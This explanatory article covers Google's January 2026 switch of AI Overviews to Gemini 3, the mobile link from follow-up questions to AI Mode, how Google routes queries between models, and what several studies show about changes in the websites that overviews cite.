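# Gemini 3 in Google's AI Overviews and the link from follow-up questions to AI Mode

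## What Google changed in January 2026

AI Overviews are short answers that a language model writes and Google places at or near the top of its search results for some questions, with links to web pages. On 27 January 2026, Google made Gemini 3, then its newest family of models, the default for AI Overviews in every country that had the feature. It also let people on phones ask a follow-up question from an overview and continue in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, without starting again. Robby Stein, vice president of product for Google Search, announced both changes in a short post, *Just ask anything*.

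### Links and ads

For most of its history, Google Search returned a ranked list of links, and people picked a page and left Google to read it. The website could then show the visitor its own ads, sell them something or offer a subscription, which is the main reason publishers wanted Google to index their pages. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, spoke of billions of clicks a day to websites on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

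Google does not charge websites for these visits. It earns its money from ads on the results page, where advertisers bid for labelled slots and mostly pay when someone clicks. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi reported that "Search and Other" advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the last three months of 2025, about 55% of the company's $113.8 billion revenue.

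Google wants people to spend time on pages where it can sell ads, but it also needs publishing to be worthwhile for the websites it searches. A list of links served both purposes fairly well. If an answer makes the click unnecessary, websites might have less reason to publish.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

AI Overviews began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). On 14 May 2024, Google started showing them to everyone in the United States. In *Generative AI in Search*, Elizabeth Reid (2024), Google's head of Search, presented them as a way to have Google piece together an answer from several pages. A year later, they were available in more than 200 countries and territories and over 40 languages, according to *AI Overviews are now available in over 200 countries and territories* (Budaraju, 2025).

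Google first splits the question into several related searches and runs them together, a technique it calls query fan-out. The model then composes its answer from the combined results rather than from its training alone. Google shows an overview only where its systems predict that it will help, so many searches get none. Rijo cites an estimate by Semrush, a marketing-data company, that overviews appear on about 13% of results pages, and adds that the share has since risen unevenly. Users cannot switch the feature off. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes the closest alternative, a "Web" filter that users can select after searching to reduce the page to text links.

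AI Mode replaces the list of results with the model's answer and lets the user keep asking questions, as with a chatbot. Google opened it to everyone in the United States on 20 May 2025, after a trial of a few months. It also relies on query fan-out. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search*, said that Google would put its most advanced models in AI Mode first, then move many features into ordinary search. The model change of January 2026 followed that order almost exactly.

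Advertising was also much more developed in AI Overviews than in AI Mode. Ads run above and below AI Overviews wherever the feature exists, and by August 2026 Rijo had listed twelve countries where Google also placed ads inside the overview. A week after the January announcement, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors on the Alphabet call that the company was in the early stages of experimenting with ads in AI Mode, for instance below the answer.

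### The Gemini 3 family

Gemini is Google's line of large language models. The third generation arrived on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model, and Google added Gemini 3 Flash in December. Flash is faster and cheaper, and in Google's own tests it performed nearly as well as Pro. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Pro scored 91.9% and Flash 90.4%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test, Pro scored 37.5% and Flash 33.7% without tools. Flash scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, with 78% against Pro's 76.2%. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash* also reported that the model was three times as fast as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of the previous generation. Speed matters a lot for a search engine because users expect pages to load almost immediately.

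None of these tests measures the quality of an AI Overview, which depends on the pages Google retrieves as well as on the model. A model that can answer graduate physics questions may still summarise a bad web page.

Gemini 3 reached AI Mode before AI Overviews. Paying subscribers in the United States could select Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode on launch day in November 2025, as Reid (2025) announced in *Google Search with Gemini 3*, and in December Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default there worldwide. AI Overviews had run on a custom version of Gemini 2.5 in the United States since May 2025, and after the November launch Google sent only the most difficult questions to Gemini 3, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. On 27 January 2026, Google made Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews instead of reserving it for those questions.

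The word "default" leaves Google free to route some queries to another model. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) described the announcement as covering "most" overviews. Stein also wrote only "Gemini 3", without specifying Pro or Flash.

### Where, and for how many people

Google described both changes as global, which was nearly right. The follow-up link worked only in countries with both AI Overviews and AI Mode, and Thurrott's *Google's AI Overviews In Search Now Let Mobile Users Ask Follow-Up Questions* named France as a market with neither. In June 2026, the list of places on Google's help page still did not include France.

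The restriction depended on the user's physical location, not their account or language. Google had added French to AI Mode in October 2025, as Thurrott reported, so French speakers in Belgium could use it while those in France could not. France got both features on 22 July 2026. Google never explained the delay. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points to France's strict rules on paying publishers and to the €250 million fine that the country's competition authority imposed on Google in March 2024, which seems a reasonable guess.

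The follow-up link was also for phones only. Desktop users had to wait until 19 May 2026, when Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that the link worked on both. (The same post moved AI Mode on to a newer default model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.)

Sundar Pichai wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* in November 2025 that AI Overviews had two billion users a month. The latest figure for AI Mode, which Pichai had given investors in October, was over 75 million users a day. Dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake because one is monthly and the other daily, and Google did not publish both on the same basis. Some coverage of the January announcement, including Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Now Powered By Gemini 3*, gave a figure of "over one billion" for AI Overviews. That figure looks outdated, since the feature had passed one billion in October 2024.

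AI Mode was therefore very likely a much smaller product than AI Overviews, where Google had just added a link to it.

### One search, before and after

Suppose someone picks up a phone and searches for "is a smart ring or a smartwatch better for tracking sleep".

Before the change, an overview at the top of the page compared the two devices in a few lines and then broke off at a "Show more" button. The ordinary results appeared below it, including product reviews, manufacturers' pages and perhaps a forum thread, with ads in their usual slots. Tapping "Show more" expanded the overview in place and added a row of cited pages to swipe through. Search Engine Roundtable's *Test* (2025) recorded this as the normal behaviour in October 2025. A shortcut labelled "Dive deeper in AI Mode" appeared at the bottom of the expanded overview.

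Suppose the answer mentioned deep sleep, and the searcher then wondered "what happens to your heart rate during deep sleep", a follow-up that Google has used as an example, according to Gadget Hacks. The obvious step was to type the question into the search box, which started a new search with a new results page and different links, quite possibly to medical sites this time. The shortcut into AI Mode was also available, but only to people who had opened the overview and scrolled to the end of it.

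After the change, the page looks the same until the searcher taps "Show more". The longer answer then opens on a separate screen that covers the search results and has an "Ask anything" bar at the bottom. The searcher types the heart-rate question there, and the reply comes in AI Mode. Google carries over the context, so the reply can take into account that the conversation began with rings and watches. To get back to the ordinary results, the searcher has to swipe the screen away or close it with a small X at the top right. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026) complained the next morning about having to use the X.

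Accounts differ on when a searcher enters AI Mode. Abner Li (2026) writes in *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* that tapping "Show more" leads straight into AI Mode's chat interface. According to Google's help page, the tap only opens a "detailed view", and AI Mode starts when the searcher types a question. Searchers will hardly notice the difference, but it matters for counting AI Mode's users, because many people tap "Show more" and never type anything.

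A person who ignores the button sees roughly what they saw before, with the links still underneath. Some people had seen the new design before the launch. Outside observers spotted a version of it in October 2025, and Stein announced a worldwide test on phones on 1 December, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Tests Blending AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2025) reported. In his January post, Stein cited this testing as the reason for the launch. He wrote that people preferred a search that flows into a conversation, and that follow-up questions that keep the context made Search more helpful. He gave no numbers and didn't explain how Google measured preference or helpfulness.

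### Two changes on one day

The new model affects what the answer contains and which pages it cites. In the sleep example, a different model might cite different reviews, and a review site could gain or lose its place in the overview without changing its text. Search Engine Journal raised this possibility on the day.

The heart-rate question used to produce a second results page, which gave medical sites another chance at a visit and Google another chance to sell an ad. With the follow-up link, the question becomes the second turn of a conversation in AI Mode. Stein promised "prominent links" throughout, while publishers expected fewer clicks.

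The two changes may well work together, with a better overview drawing more people into AI Mode. But a better overview could also answer the question fully, so that the person neither clicks a link nor asks anything further.

Gemini 3 and the follow-up link reached phones on the same date in January, which makes their separate effects harder to measure. If a website lost visitors in February 2026, the new model might have stopped citing it, or its readers might have moved to AI Mode. Comparing phones with desktops can partly separate these explanations, because desktops also got the new model in January but didn't get the link until May. A drop on phones but not on desktops would point towards the link. The comparison is rough because people search for different things on their phones, and because the December test had already given some phone users the new design.

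## How Google chooses the model that writes an overview

Google chooses the model for each AI Overview by estimating how hard the question is. It sends hard questions to a stronger model and easy ones to a faster model, which engineers call model routing. Google announced routing for overviews eleven days before making Gemini 3 the default, and was still using it in November 2026. Knowing the default is therefore not enough to tell which model wrote a particular overview, which makes it harder to compare overviews from before and after January.

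### What happens to a query

The fullest official description, which Reid gave in November 2025, is one sentence long. Search would "intelligently route your most challenging questions" to Gemini 3 Pro and keep using faster models for simpler tasks. Reid called Pro a "frontier model", the industry's term for a company's most capable models. Filled out a little, the process for an overview looks like this:

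1. A query arrives, and Google decides whether an overview would help.
2. If so, an automatic system estimates how difficult the question is.
3. Google passes an ordinary question to a fast model and a difficult one to a slower, more capable model.
4. That model writes the answer from the search results, and Google puts it on the page.

The order of these steps is partly guesswork, because Google could just as well run the searches and look at the results before choosing a model. Searchers see none of this process. Some people can pick a model from a menu in AI Mode, but Google chooses the model for overviews.

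The earlier question about whether a smart ring or a smartwatch is better for tracking sleep is a fairly ordinary comparison, which a fast model can presumably handle. If the searcher adds that they work night shifts, have an irregular heartbeat and want to spend less than $200, the question has several conditions that interact, so it is a better candidate for the stronger model.

But nobody outside Google can check this. Google has publicly described the questions it sends to the stronger model only as "most challenging", "toughest" and "complex". It has not said whether it judges difficulty by a question's length, its subject, the number of conditions in it, or how far the search results disagree.

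There are two common ways to build a router. One is to predict the difficulty from the question alone. Engineers collect past questions, record where a fast, cheap model did about as well as an expensive one, and train a small program to recognise similar cases. This is quick, but the prediction is made without an answer to check. The other way is to let the cheap model answer first, check the result, and pass the question to the expensive model only if the answer looks weak. This gives the router more information, but the hardest questions take longest because two models run one after the other. Prediction seems likelier for a results page that has to load at once, but Google hasn't confirmed either method.

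Any router will sometimes choose the wrong model. Google wastes a little time and money if an easy question goes to the strong model, but the searcher may get a poor answer if a hard question goes to the fast one. Some hard questions can look easy because they are short, such as a six-word question about whether two medicines are safe together.

Google has also not disclosed what share of overview queries it sends to the stronger model, and this is probably the more important omission. A description of the default model would cover nearly all the overviews people read if that share were 1%, but would leave out a large part of them if it were 30%.

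Not knowing how often Google uses its better model also makes outside tests harder to interpret. Researchers who test overviews tend to pick somewhat difficult questions, because easy ones reveal little. If Google sends those questions to its better model, the tests could make overviews look more accurate than they are for ordinary searches.

### From November to January

Before Gemini 3, Google did not always name the model it used in Search. Around the end of August 2025, Stein announced an update to AI Mode's model that improved answers to complex science and mathematics questions. Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, called it a big "under-the-hood upgrade". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Model Updated* (2025) noted that neither of them said whether it was a new Gemini model.

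Gemini 3 got much more publicity. It came to AI Mode on its launch day, 18 November 2025, which Stein told reporters was a first for Search (Fortune, 2025). Subscribers to Google's paid AI Pro and Ultra plans had to pick it from a menu because Google had not yet launched the router. Reid promised it in "the coming weeks", again for paying subscribers in the United States.

On 26 November, Google began automatically routing the toughest questions in AI Mode to Gemini 3 Pro, so subscribers no longer had to open the menu to get the stronger model. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025) reported the change, which Fox had announced on X.

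On 17 December, Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default model in AI Mode and opened Gemini 3 Pro to everyone in the United States under the menu label "Thinking with 3 Pro". From then on, Flash answered unless the user chose Pro or, for subscribers, the router selected it.

AI Overviews followed on 16 January 2026. Stein wrote on X that they "now tap into Gemini 3 Pro for complex topics", while unnamed faster models would continue to handle simpler ones. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026) reproduced the post, which limited the change to English searches by paying subscribers in any country.

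The new default of 27 January, by contrast, needed no subscription.

The January router applied only to subscribers to a paid AI plan, so it did not affect most Google users' searches. According to the public record, their overviews went directly from an older model to Gemini 3 on or soon after 27 January. Before-and-after comparisons are therefore somewhat cleaner than the timeline suggests, at least for researchers who collected overviews without a paid account.

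### Did Gemini 3 reach overviews in November?

Engadget instead reports that Google first put Gemini 3 into AI Overviews in November 2025, through a router for the most difficult questions. Search Engine Roundtable wrote in January that Google had said this in November but then "edited its story" to cover AI Mode only. Both accounts seem slightly wrong.

According to Search Engine Roundtable's own November article, Fox's 26 November post on X originally mentioned both AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Fox edited it about 30 minutes later to mention only AI Mode. Reid's blog post of 18 November was a separate announcement, and it still named both products in September 2026. The January article probably treated the two announcements as one.

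Reid's post doesn't support Engadget's version either, because it described something Google was going to do. Fox's correction suggests that by 26 November Google had done only the AI Mode half. Stein's January post then presented the overview half as new and compared it to what Google already did in AI Mode. The Decoder's *Google upgrades AI Overviews with Gemini 3 Pro for complex queries* also described the change as an extension from one product to the other, as did Barry Schwartz's *Some Google AI Overviews now use Gemini 3 Pro*. These aren't really independent confirmations, because all the reports rest on Stein's post and Schwartz also runs Search Engine Roundtable.

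Google most likely announced routing for both products on 18 November, switched it on in AI Mode on 26 November, and switched it on in AI Overviews on 16 January. Engadget appears to have mistaken the plan for the launch. Google may instead have quietly started routing in AI Overviews in the United States in November or December, then expanded it to other countries in January. That would fit Reid's promise of a US launch and Stein's announcement of a global one, but Stein described overviews as gaining Gemini 3 Pro, not as gaining it in more places.

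The dates matter for any study that uses December 2025 as its "before" period. If Engadget were right, Gemini 3 would already have written some of that month's overviews, and the study would be comparing Gemini 3 partly with itself. If the likelier dates are correct, December is a fair baseline for the change of model, even though Google was already testing the new follow-up design on some phones.

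### What "default" leaves open

In January, Google named only the Gemini 3 family, without specifying Flash or Pro, so it did not make clear whether or how it still routed queries to different models.

Google may have stopped routing questions between models on 27 January and started using a single model for all of them. Or it may have kept routing but started choosing among Gemini 3 models, with a fast one for most questions and Pro for the hardest.

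The second reading, that Google did not withdraw the routing it had announced eleven days earlier, is much more plausible. Search Engine Roundtable was unsure, writing that the subscribers' version "was/is live", but later statements from Google support this reading. In July 2026, Rajan Patel, a vice president of engineering for Search, described a newly released model as "one of the models that Search queries get routed to", depending on the question. In November, Google was again sending the hardest overview questions to a particular model. Google could have switched routing off in January and rebuilt it by the summer, but there is no obvious reason why it would.

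If so, the January change mainly affected ordinary questions, which had previously gone to unnamed "faster models". Google was already sending the hardest questions from subscribers searching in English to Gemini 3 Pro.

The fast model was probably Flash, or a version of it that Google had adapted for overviews, as it had done with Gemini 2.5. Google had picked Flash for AI Mode only six weeks before, and people who open a chat page will presumably wait longer for an answer than people glancing at search results. A slower, more expensive model would make little sense on the busier page. This is still an inference, because the January wording would also cover a Gemini 3 version of Flash-Lite, Google's line of smaller models.

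It is also unclear whether people without a subscription got Gemini 3 Pro for their hardest questions after 27 January. Stein had limited that routing to subscribers, and the new announcement didn't mention the limit. If it still applied, two people asking the same difficult question could have got overviews from different models because only one of them paid for an AI plan. It is hard to say how much this mattered, since Flash came close to Pro in Google's own tests.

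### Routing does not move the user

Some people in the search industry understood routing to mean that Google would move searchers with difficult questions from ordinary search to AI Mode. The idea came from Jonathon Heard, Google's industry head for insurance, who spoke at the London headquarters of the insurance firm Simply Business in the week of the Gemini 3 launch. He said that for very long and complex queries, where traditional search had no good answer, Google would "auto-route those queries into AI Mode".

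This would have been a big change, because a person could have typed a question into the normal search box and landed on a page with no ordinary list of results. Search Engine Land reported the remarks in *Google Search to route complex queries to Gemini 3* and asked Google about them. Google replied that Heard did not work on the Search team and had not described the plan accurately. Google said it might use Gemini 3 for a complex query but would not redirect the searcher to AI Mode.

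Heard seems to have combined two parts of Reid's announcement. Reid described interactive graphics that Gemini 3 could build in AI Mode and gave the example of a simulation of three bodies pulling on each other by gravity. Heard used nearly the same example. Reid also promised to route hard questions to Gemini 3. A reader could easily conclude from the two statements that hard questions had to go to AI Mode, because the graphics were there.

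People had some reason to believe it. Google had hinted that AI Mode might become the default form of Search, then backed away when Stein told Search Engine Land not to "read too much into this". The January launch probably reinforced the belief, because Google announced a new model for overviews and a new way into AI Mode in the same paragraph.

Google chooses the model that writes an overview without asking the searcher, who stays on the results page with the usual links below the overview. To enter AI Mode, the searcher has to do something, such as type a follow-up question. They can do this or not, whether Gemini 3 Pro or a much smaller model wrote the overview.

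### Which model has written overviews since January

Google changed the default in AI Mode twice more during 2026 and announced both changes clearly. It was much vaguer about AI Overviews.

The first change came on 19 May, when Google moved AI Mode to Gemini 3.5 Flash but did not describe it as the new default for overviews. Search Engine Journal's report on the announcement, *Google’s New Search Box Hands Queries To AI Agents, I/O Reveals*, still gave Gemini 3 as the default for overviews, as it had been since January. For a while, a searcher who asked a follow-up question probably went from an overview written by Gemini 3 to a newer model in AI Mode.

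In July, Google said that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, its fastest and cheapest model of that generation, was "rolling out in Google Search", but didn't say where in Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) explicitly assumed that this included AI Overviews and AI Mode. Patel's comment about routing came a day later, in answer to a question about this model. It confirmed that Google would send some search queries to Flash-Lite, but not that the model would write overviews.

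Flash-Lite probably wrote the ordinary overviews. It produces about 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so it would take a little under 0.6 seconds to write an overview of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, not counting the searches or any reasoning beforehand. Google also reported that Flash-Lite beat the older and larger Gemini 3 Flash on several tests, including SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test (54.2% against 49.6%), and OSWorld-Verified, which measures how well a model operates a computer (74.0% against 65.1%). Neither test involves summarising web pages, but if Gemini 3 Flash was writing the ordinary overviews, Google had little reason to keep using it once a faster model also scored higher.

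Over the autumn, Google added stronger models to AI Mode for paying subscribers. It added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, the day of the model's release (Southern, 2026, *Google Adds Gemini 3.8 Flash To AI Mode*), and Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon*). Gemini 4 Carbon followed in November and Gemini 4 Neon on 3 December, the latest addition reported in Schwartz (2026), *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*. None of these additions changed the default model for overviews, and headlines about a new Gemini "in Search" usually refer to a new option for subscribers.

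On 12 November, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode for all users and began using it in AI Overviews for only the hardest questions, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). Gemini 3 had become the default for overviews ten weeks after it arrived in AI Mode, whereas Hydrogen went into both products on the day of its release.

*Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described Hydrogen as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks. In January, Google had sent the hardest overview questions to its frontier model, but by November it was sending them to a fast model. At that time, Google's page about Search called Carbon the "new frontier model in Search".

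That may not mean worse answers. *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* (Owen, 2026) reports Google's claim that Hydrogen scores higher than Argon, one of its frontier models, on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability. Fast models have improved so quickly that a new one can overtake a frontier model only weeks older. Google released Hydrogen to everyone, so it has probably dropped January's rule that only subscribers' hardest questions get the better model.

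Google had begun a core update, one of its periodic broad changes to how it ranks pages, two days earlier, which made the new model's effect hard to measure. If a website gained or lost visitors in mid-November, the cause could have been the update, the new model or both.

Users can't easily check which model they are getting, even in AI Mode. In mid-November, Google removed the model's name from the bar at the top of AI Mode, including for people who had picked a model themselves. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Patel confirmed this was intentional and said Google was looking for the right way to bring back an indicator.

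As of early December 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen writes the overviews for the hardest questions. For all other questions, the last default that Google clearly announced was "Gemini 3", in January. Google has released several faster and better models in the ten months since, so the default is probably no longer Gemini 3 itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is the best guess for at least some of these questions, but Google has not confirmed it.

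## Which websites the overviews cite

Overviews draw on web pages that Google's search system finds, whichever model writes them. Many of these pages don't rank near the top for the user's question, because Google also searches for related questions. In the month after Gemini 3 became the default, overviews contained about a third more links, and YouTube's share of those links grew. Tens of thousands of small websites started or stopped being cited, but much of that turnover would probably have happened under the old model too.

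### From one question to a list of links

Take the earlier search, "is a smart ring or a smartwatch better for tracking sleep". Google doesn't publish the extra searches it makes for a question, so the ones below are invented. The steps follow Google's descriptions of query fan-out:

1. The model turns the question into several narrower searches, such as "smart ring sleep tracking accuracy", "smartwatch battery life overnight" and "is it comfortable to sleep in a smartwatch".
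2. Google runs these searches at the same time, and each one returns its own ranked list of pages.
3. Google merges the lists into one pool.
4. The model writes a single answer from the pages in the pool.
5. Google attaches links to pages that are meant to support the answer.

Google's example for site owners is a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds, which might prompt extra searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google Search, described the same process on a Google podcast, according to Search Engine Journal. The last two steps can overlap. Google's earlier guide, *AI features and your website*, explained that its models look for more supporting pages while still producing the answer.

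Suppose a sleep laboratory has published a test of smart rings against hospital equipment. The page never mentions smartwatches, so it might rank 150th for the original question. But it could rank third for "smart ring sleep tracking accuracy", which puts it in the pool of pages the overview can cite. A general review that ranks first for the original question may get no link if other pages cover each part of the answer better.

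Google has described overviews as backed by "top web results", a claim that *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tests. With fan-out, the cited pages may be top results for searches the user never made, so the claim can be true even when those pages are far from the top of the results the user sees.

Reid wrote in November 2025 that fan-out with Gemini 3 could perform "even more searches" and find content it might previously have missed. Google gave no numbers, and the announcement came two months before the model became the default for overviews. If the statement also holds for overviews, more searches should find more pages to cite. Answers should then contain more links, with a smaller share of them from the top ten ordinary search results.

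### SE Ranking's counts before and after

The most detailed before-and-after figures come from SE Ranking, which sells tools for monitoring search results. It recorded the overviews for 100,000 US search phrases, 5,000 in each of 20 subjects, on 5 January 2026 and again on 29 January, two days after the switch to Gemini 3.

Around the time of the January comparison, search specialists, including Lily Ray, were noticing overviews whose sources had disappeared or been replaced by Google's own links and large YouTube panels. Google said this was a bug. Khromova (2026) published the comparison on 11 February in *Gemini 3 and a Google bug left 1 in 10 AI Overviews* and warned that it mixed the effects of the new model with those of the bug. SE Ranking repeated the count later in February, after Google had fixed most of the problem, and Deda (2026) reported the results in *Gemini 3 impact on AI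 Overviews*.

| | 5 January, old model | 29 January, Gemini 3 with the fault | February, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with an overview | 60.85% | 55.21% | 59.73% |
| Overviews without any sources | 0.11% | 10.63% | 1.27% |
| Average sources per overview | 11.55 | 12.1 | 15.22 |
| Different domains cited | 89,262 | about 78,200 | 97,574 |

(A domain here is a whole website, such as youtube.com, however many of its pages Google cites.)

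Khromova concluded in early February that the pool of cited domains had shrunk by 14%. Deda reported two weeks later that it had grown by 9.3%. The fault explains most of the reversal. On 29 January Google showed fewer overviews, and more than one in ten of those had no source list, so there were simply fewer places in which a website could appear. A site that normally got one link in the whole sample vanished from the count if its one overview had lost its sources. (The 14% was also slightly too high. Khromova's counts of lost and new domains imply a fall of 12.4%, and 14% is what comes out if one divides by the smaller total.)

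The fault also explains why overviews seemed to become less common. Khromova had found fewer of them in every subject and wrote that Gemini 3 had reversed a year of growth. By late February their rate was back to 59.73%, almost the same as the 59.75% that SE Ranking had measured in December.

Some overviews still had no sources after the repair. At this sample size, the percentages correspond to roughly 70 such overviews before the switch, 5,900 during the fault and 760 after it. Deda suggests that 1.27% may be the new normal. That is possible, but one measurement soon after a repair can't establish it, and another team's data from December, described below, imply that about 0.7% of overviews had no sources even under the old model.

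The increase in sources per answer looks more solid. It happened in all 20 subjects, from 6.1% in insurance to 75.9% in sports and exercise, and it fits Google's statement about running more searches. The growth in domains is weaker evidence of variety, although Deda presents it as a sign that Gemini 3 uses a more diverse set of publishers. Multiplying the number of overviews by the average number of sources gives roughly 700,000 links in early January and 900,000 in late February, and an increase that large would bring in some new websites under any system. Links rose by about 28% and domains by only 9.3%, so the average number of links per domain rose from 7.8 to 9.2.

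The 33 large media outlets that SE Ranking tracked had about 18,200 links, up from about 15,200, based on their share of the total. Their combined share fell from 2.17% to 2.03% because the total grew faster, and Deda describes traditional media as losing ground. Whether a link among fifteen is worth as much as a link among eleven depends on how many people click.

Of the 89,262 domains the overviews cited in early January, 37,870 (42.4%) were missing in late February, and 46,182 new ones had appeared. Only one of the 500 most-cited domains disappeared.

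In Khromova's figures for late January, about 81% of domains with three citations kept at least one, compared with only half of those with one or two. Nearly half of cited domains did change, but the change was less dramatic than that sounds, because most of the websites that dropped out had appeared in only one or two of some 60,000 answers. If every lost domain had held two links, together they would have accounted for about 11% of all the links in the January sample.

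### How much of the concentration is YouTube

Deda also reports that citations became 44% more concentrated, with the leading websites taking a bigger share even as the total number of websites grew. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. One takes each website's percentage share of the citations, squares it and adds up the squares. SE Ranking's figures fit if the total is then divided by 100:

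index = (share₁² + share₂² + share₃² + …) ÷ 100

SE Ranking's index of citation concentration rose from 1.0 before Gemini 3 to 1.22 during the fault and 1.44 after it. The index would be 100 if one website had every citation, and 1 if 100 websites had 1% each.

Because the shares are squared, a website with ten times the share of another counts a hundred times as much. YouTube had 10.74% of citations in February, and 10.74% squared is about 1.15%, so YouTube alone contributes 1.15 of the 1.44.

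| Website | Share of citations, February | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 10.74% | 1.15 |
| Reddit | 4.01% | 0.16 |
| Facebook | 1.85% | 0.03 |
| The next seven together | 6.08% | 0.06 |
| About 97,560 other domains | 77.32% | about 0.03 |

The bottom row contains more than three quarters of all citations but barely affects the index, which mostly reflects citations of YouTube.

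YouTube also accounts for the increase after the fault. Its share was 9.40% on 29 January, which contributed 0.88 to the index. Without YouTube, the index would have fallen slightly, from 0.34 on that date to 0.29 in late February. Neither post gives a figure for YouTube's share in early January, but if the other websites contributed about as much then as later, YouTube's share must have been a little over 8%.

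Google's overviews cited YouTube, which Google owns, considerably more often in February than in early January. Of the ten most-cited websites, only YouTube and Facebook gained share of citations, and SE Ranking's data don't show a general shift in citations from small websites to large ones.

Deda adds that concentration rose in 15 of the 20 subjects, but this claim is unreliable because the table behind it matches, to the second decimal place in every subject, the one Khromova had published two weeks earlier for 29 January. The overall index moved from 1.22 to 1.44 between those counts, so the figures for all 20 subjects could hardly have stayed the same. SE Ranking most likely reused the old table by mistake, which would mean that the February figures by subject are missing and that the rise in 15 subjects describes the period of the fault. Khromova's table of how often overviews appeared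 also has problems, such as listing food and beverage twice. The overall totals are much more consistent than the breakdowns.

### Would the websites have changed anyway?

Attributing the disappearance of 42% of domains to Gemini 3 requires knowing how many disappear in an ordinary month. SE Ranking doesn't report this in either post. It could have worked it out by comparing its records of the same 100,000 searches from 10 November and 13 December 2025, when the old model was still the default.

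Ordinary turnover among the cited links is high. For *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran the same searches about two months apart in the summer of 2025. They compared the lists of links by Jaccard similarity, the number of links in both lists divided by the number in either. The score was 18% for AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary search results. Two lists of ten links with a score of 18% share about three links.

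Some of the variation in cited sources appears even between identical searches made at the same moment. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, a paper for the information-retrieval conference SIGIR, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent Google the same 100 queries twice at the same time, from the same simulated location and type of device. The sources in the two sets of overviews had a Jaccard similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for ordinary results. In lists of ten, a similarity of 0.66 means about two links were replaced. Small changes in wording, such as "what's" instead of "what is", made the lists differ more.

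Fan-out may explain this instability. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for 90 days and found that the pages they cited drifted steadily. It attributed the drift to the new searches the systems generate for every answer and to changes in the search results themselves. The study did not cover AI Overviews, but they also rely on generated searches.

Links ordinarily change so often that a website cited once across 60,000 answers has a good chance of losing that link within a month or two, whatever model Google uses. Half of the domains with one or two citations in SE Ranking's data disappeared from the overviews between 5 and 29 January, which may be close to what chance alone would produce.

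The best comparison over time comes from SISTRIX, a German company that also sells search data, but its results suggest the opposite. SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift* tracked 82,619 prompts across AI Overviews, AI Mode and ChatGPT in six countries, weekly from 17 December 2025 to 8 April 2026. The switch to Gemini 3 came in the middle of that period. For 53% of the overview prompts, the cited domains did not change in 17 weeks. Another 28% had isolated changes, and in the remaining 19% nearly half the domains were new each week. A search for a type of car battery produced the same 11 domains for 12 weeks, while "city break over Christmas" produced a different set every week.

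If over half of overviews kept exactly the same websites from before the switch until April, Gemini 3 can't have changed the sources of most answers. The text still changed from week to week in 87% of the stable cases, so SISTRIX was not just looking at saved copies of old overviews.

This stability is hard to reconcile with the other studies. The results differ partly because SISTRIX counts domains instead of pages, so an overview that swaps one YouTube video for another counts as unchanged. This might explain how SE Ranking found a third more links per answer while so many of SISTRIX's lists stayed the same, if Gemini 3 added pages from websites it was already citing. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and SISTRIX's own numbers don't quite agree with each other. Its chart gives 5% new domains a week for overviews, although the frequently changing 19% would alone bring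 the average to almost 9%.

SISTRIX disagrees with Kirsten and colleagues about how much the cited sources normally change, but both sets of findings make it hard to say that Gemini 3 caused the turnover SE Ranking found. Either such turnover was already common, or most overviews barely changed when the model changed.

SE Ranking also counted only the links in the panel to the right of the overview, not those in the text. If Gemini 3 had moved links from the text to the panel, the average would have risen without Google citing anything new. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that in 121 overviews with sources, every page linked in the text also appeared in the panel, so counting the panel alone would have missed nothing. The panel held 7.17 pages on average, against 5.83 in the text. The sample is small and all about shopping, though, and Google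 could have arranged the links differently in January.

The follow-up link that Google launched on the same day is an unlikely cause, because a right-hand panel is a desktop layout and desktop users didn't get the link until May.

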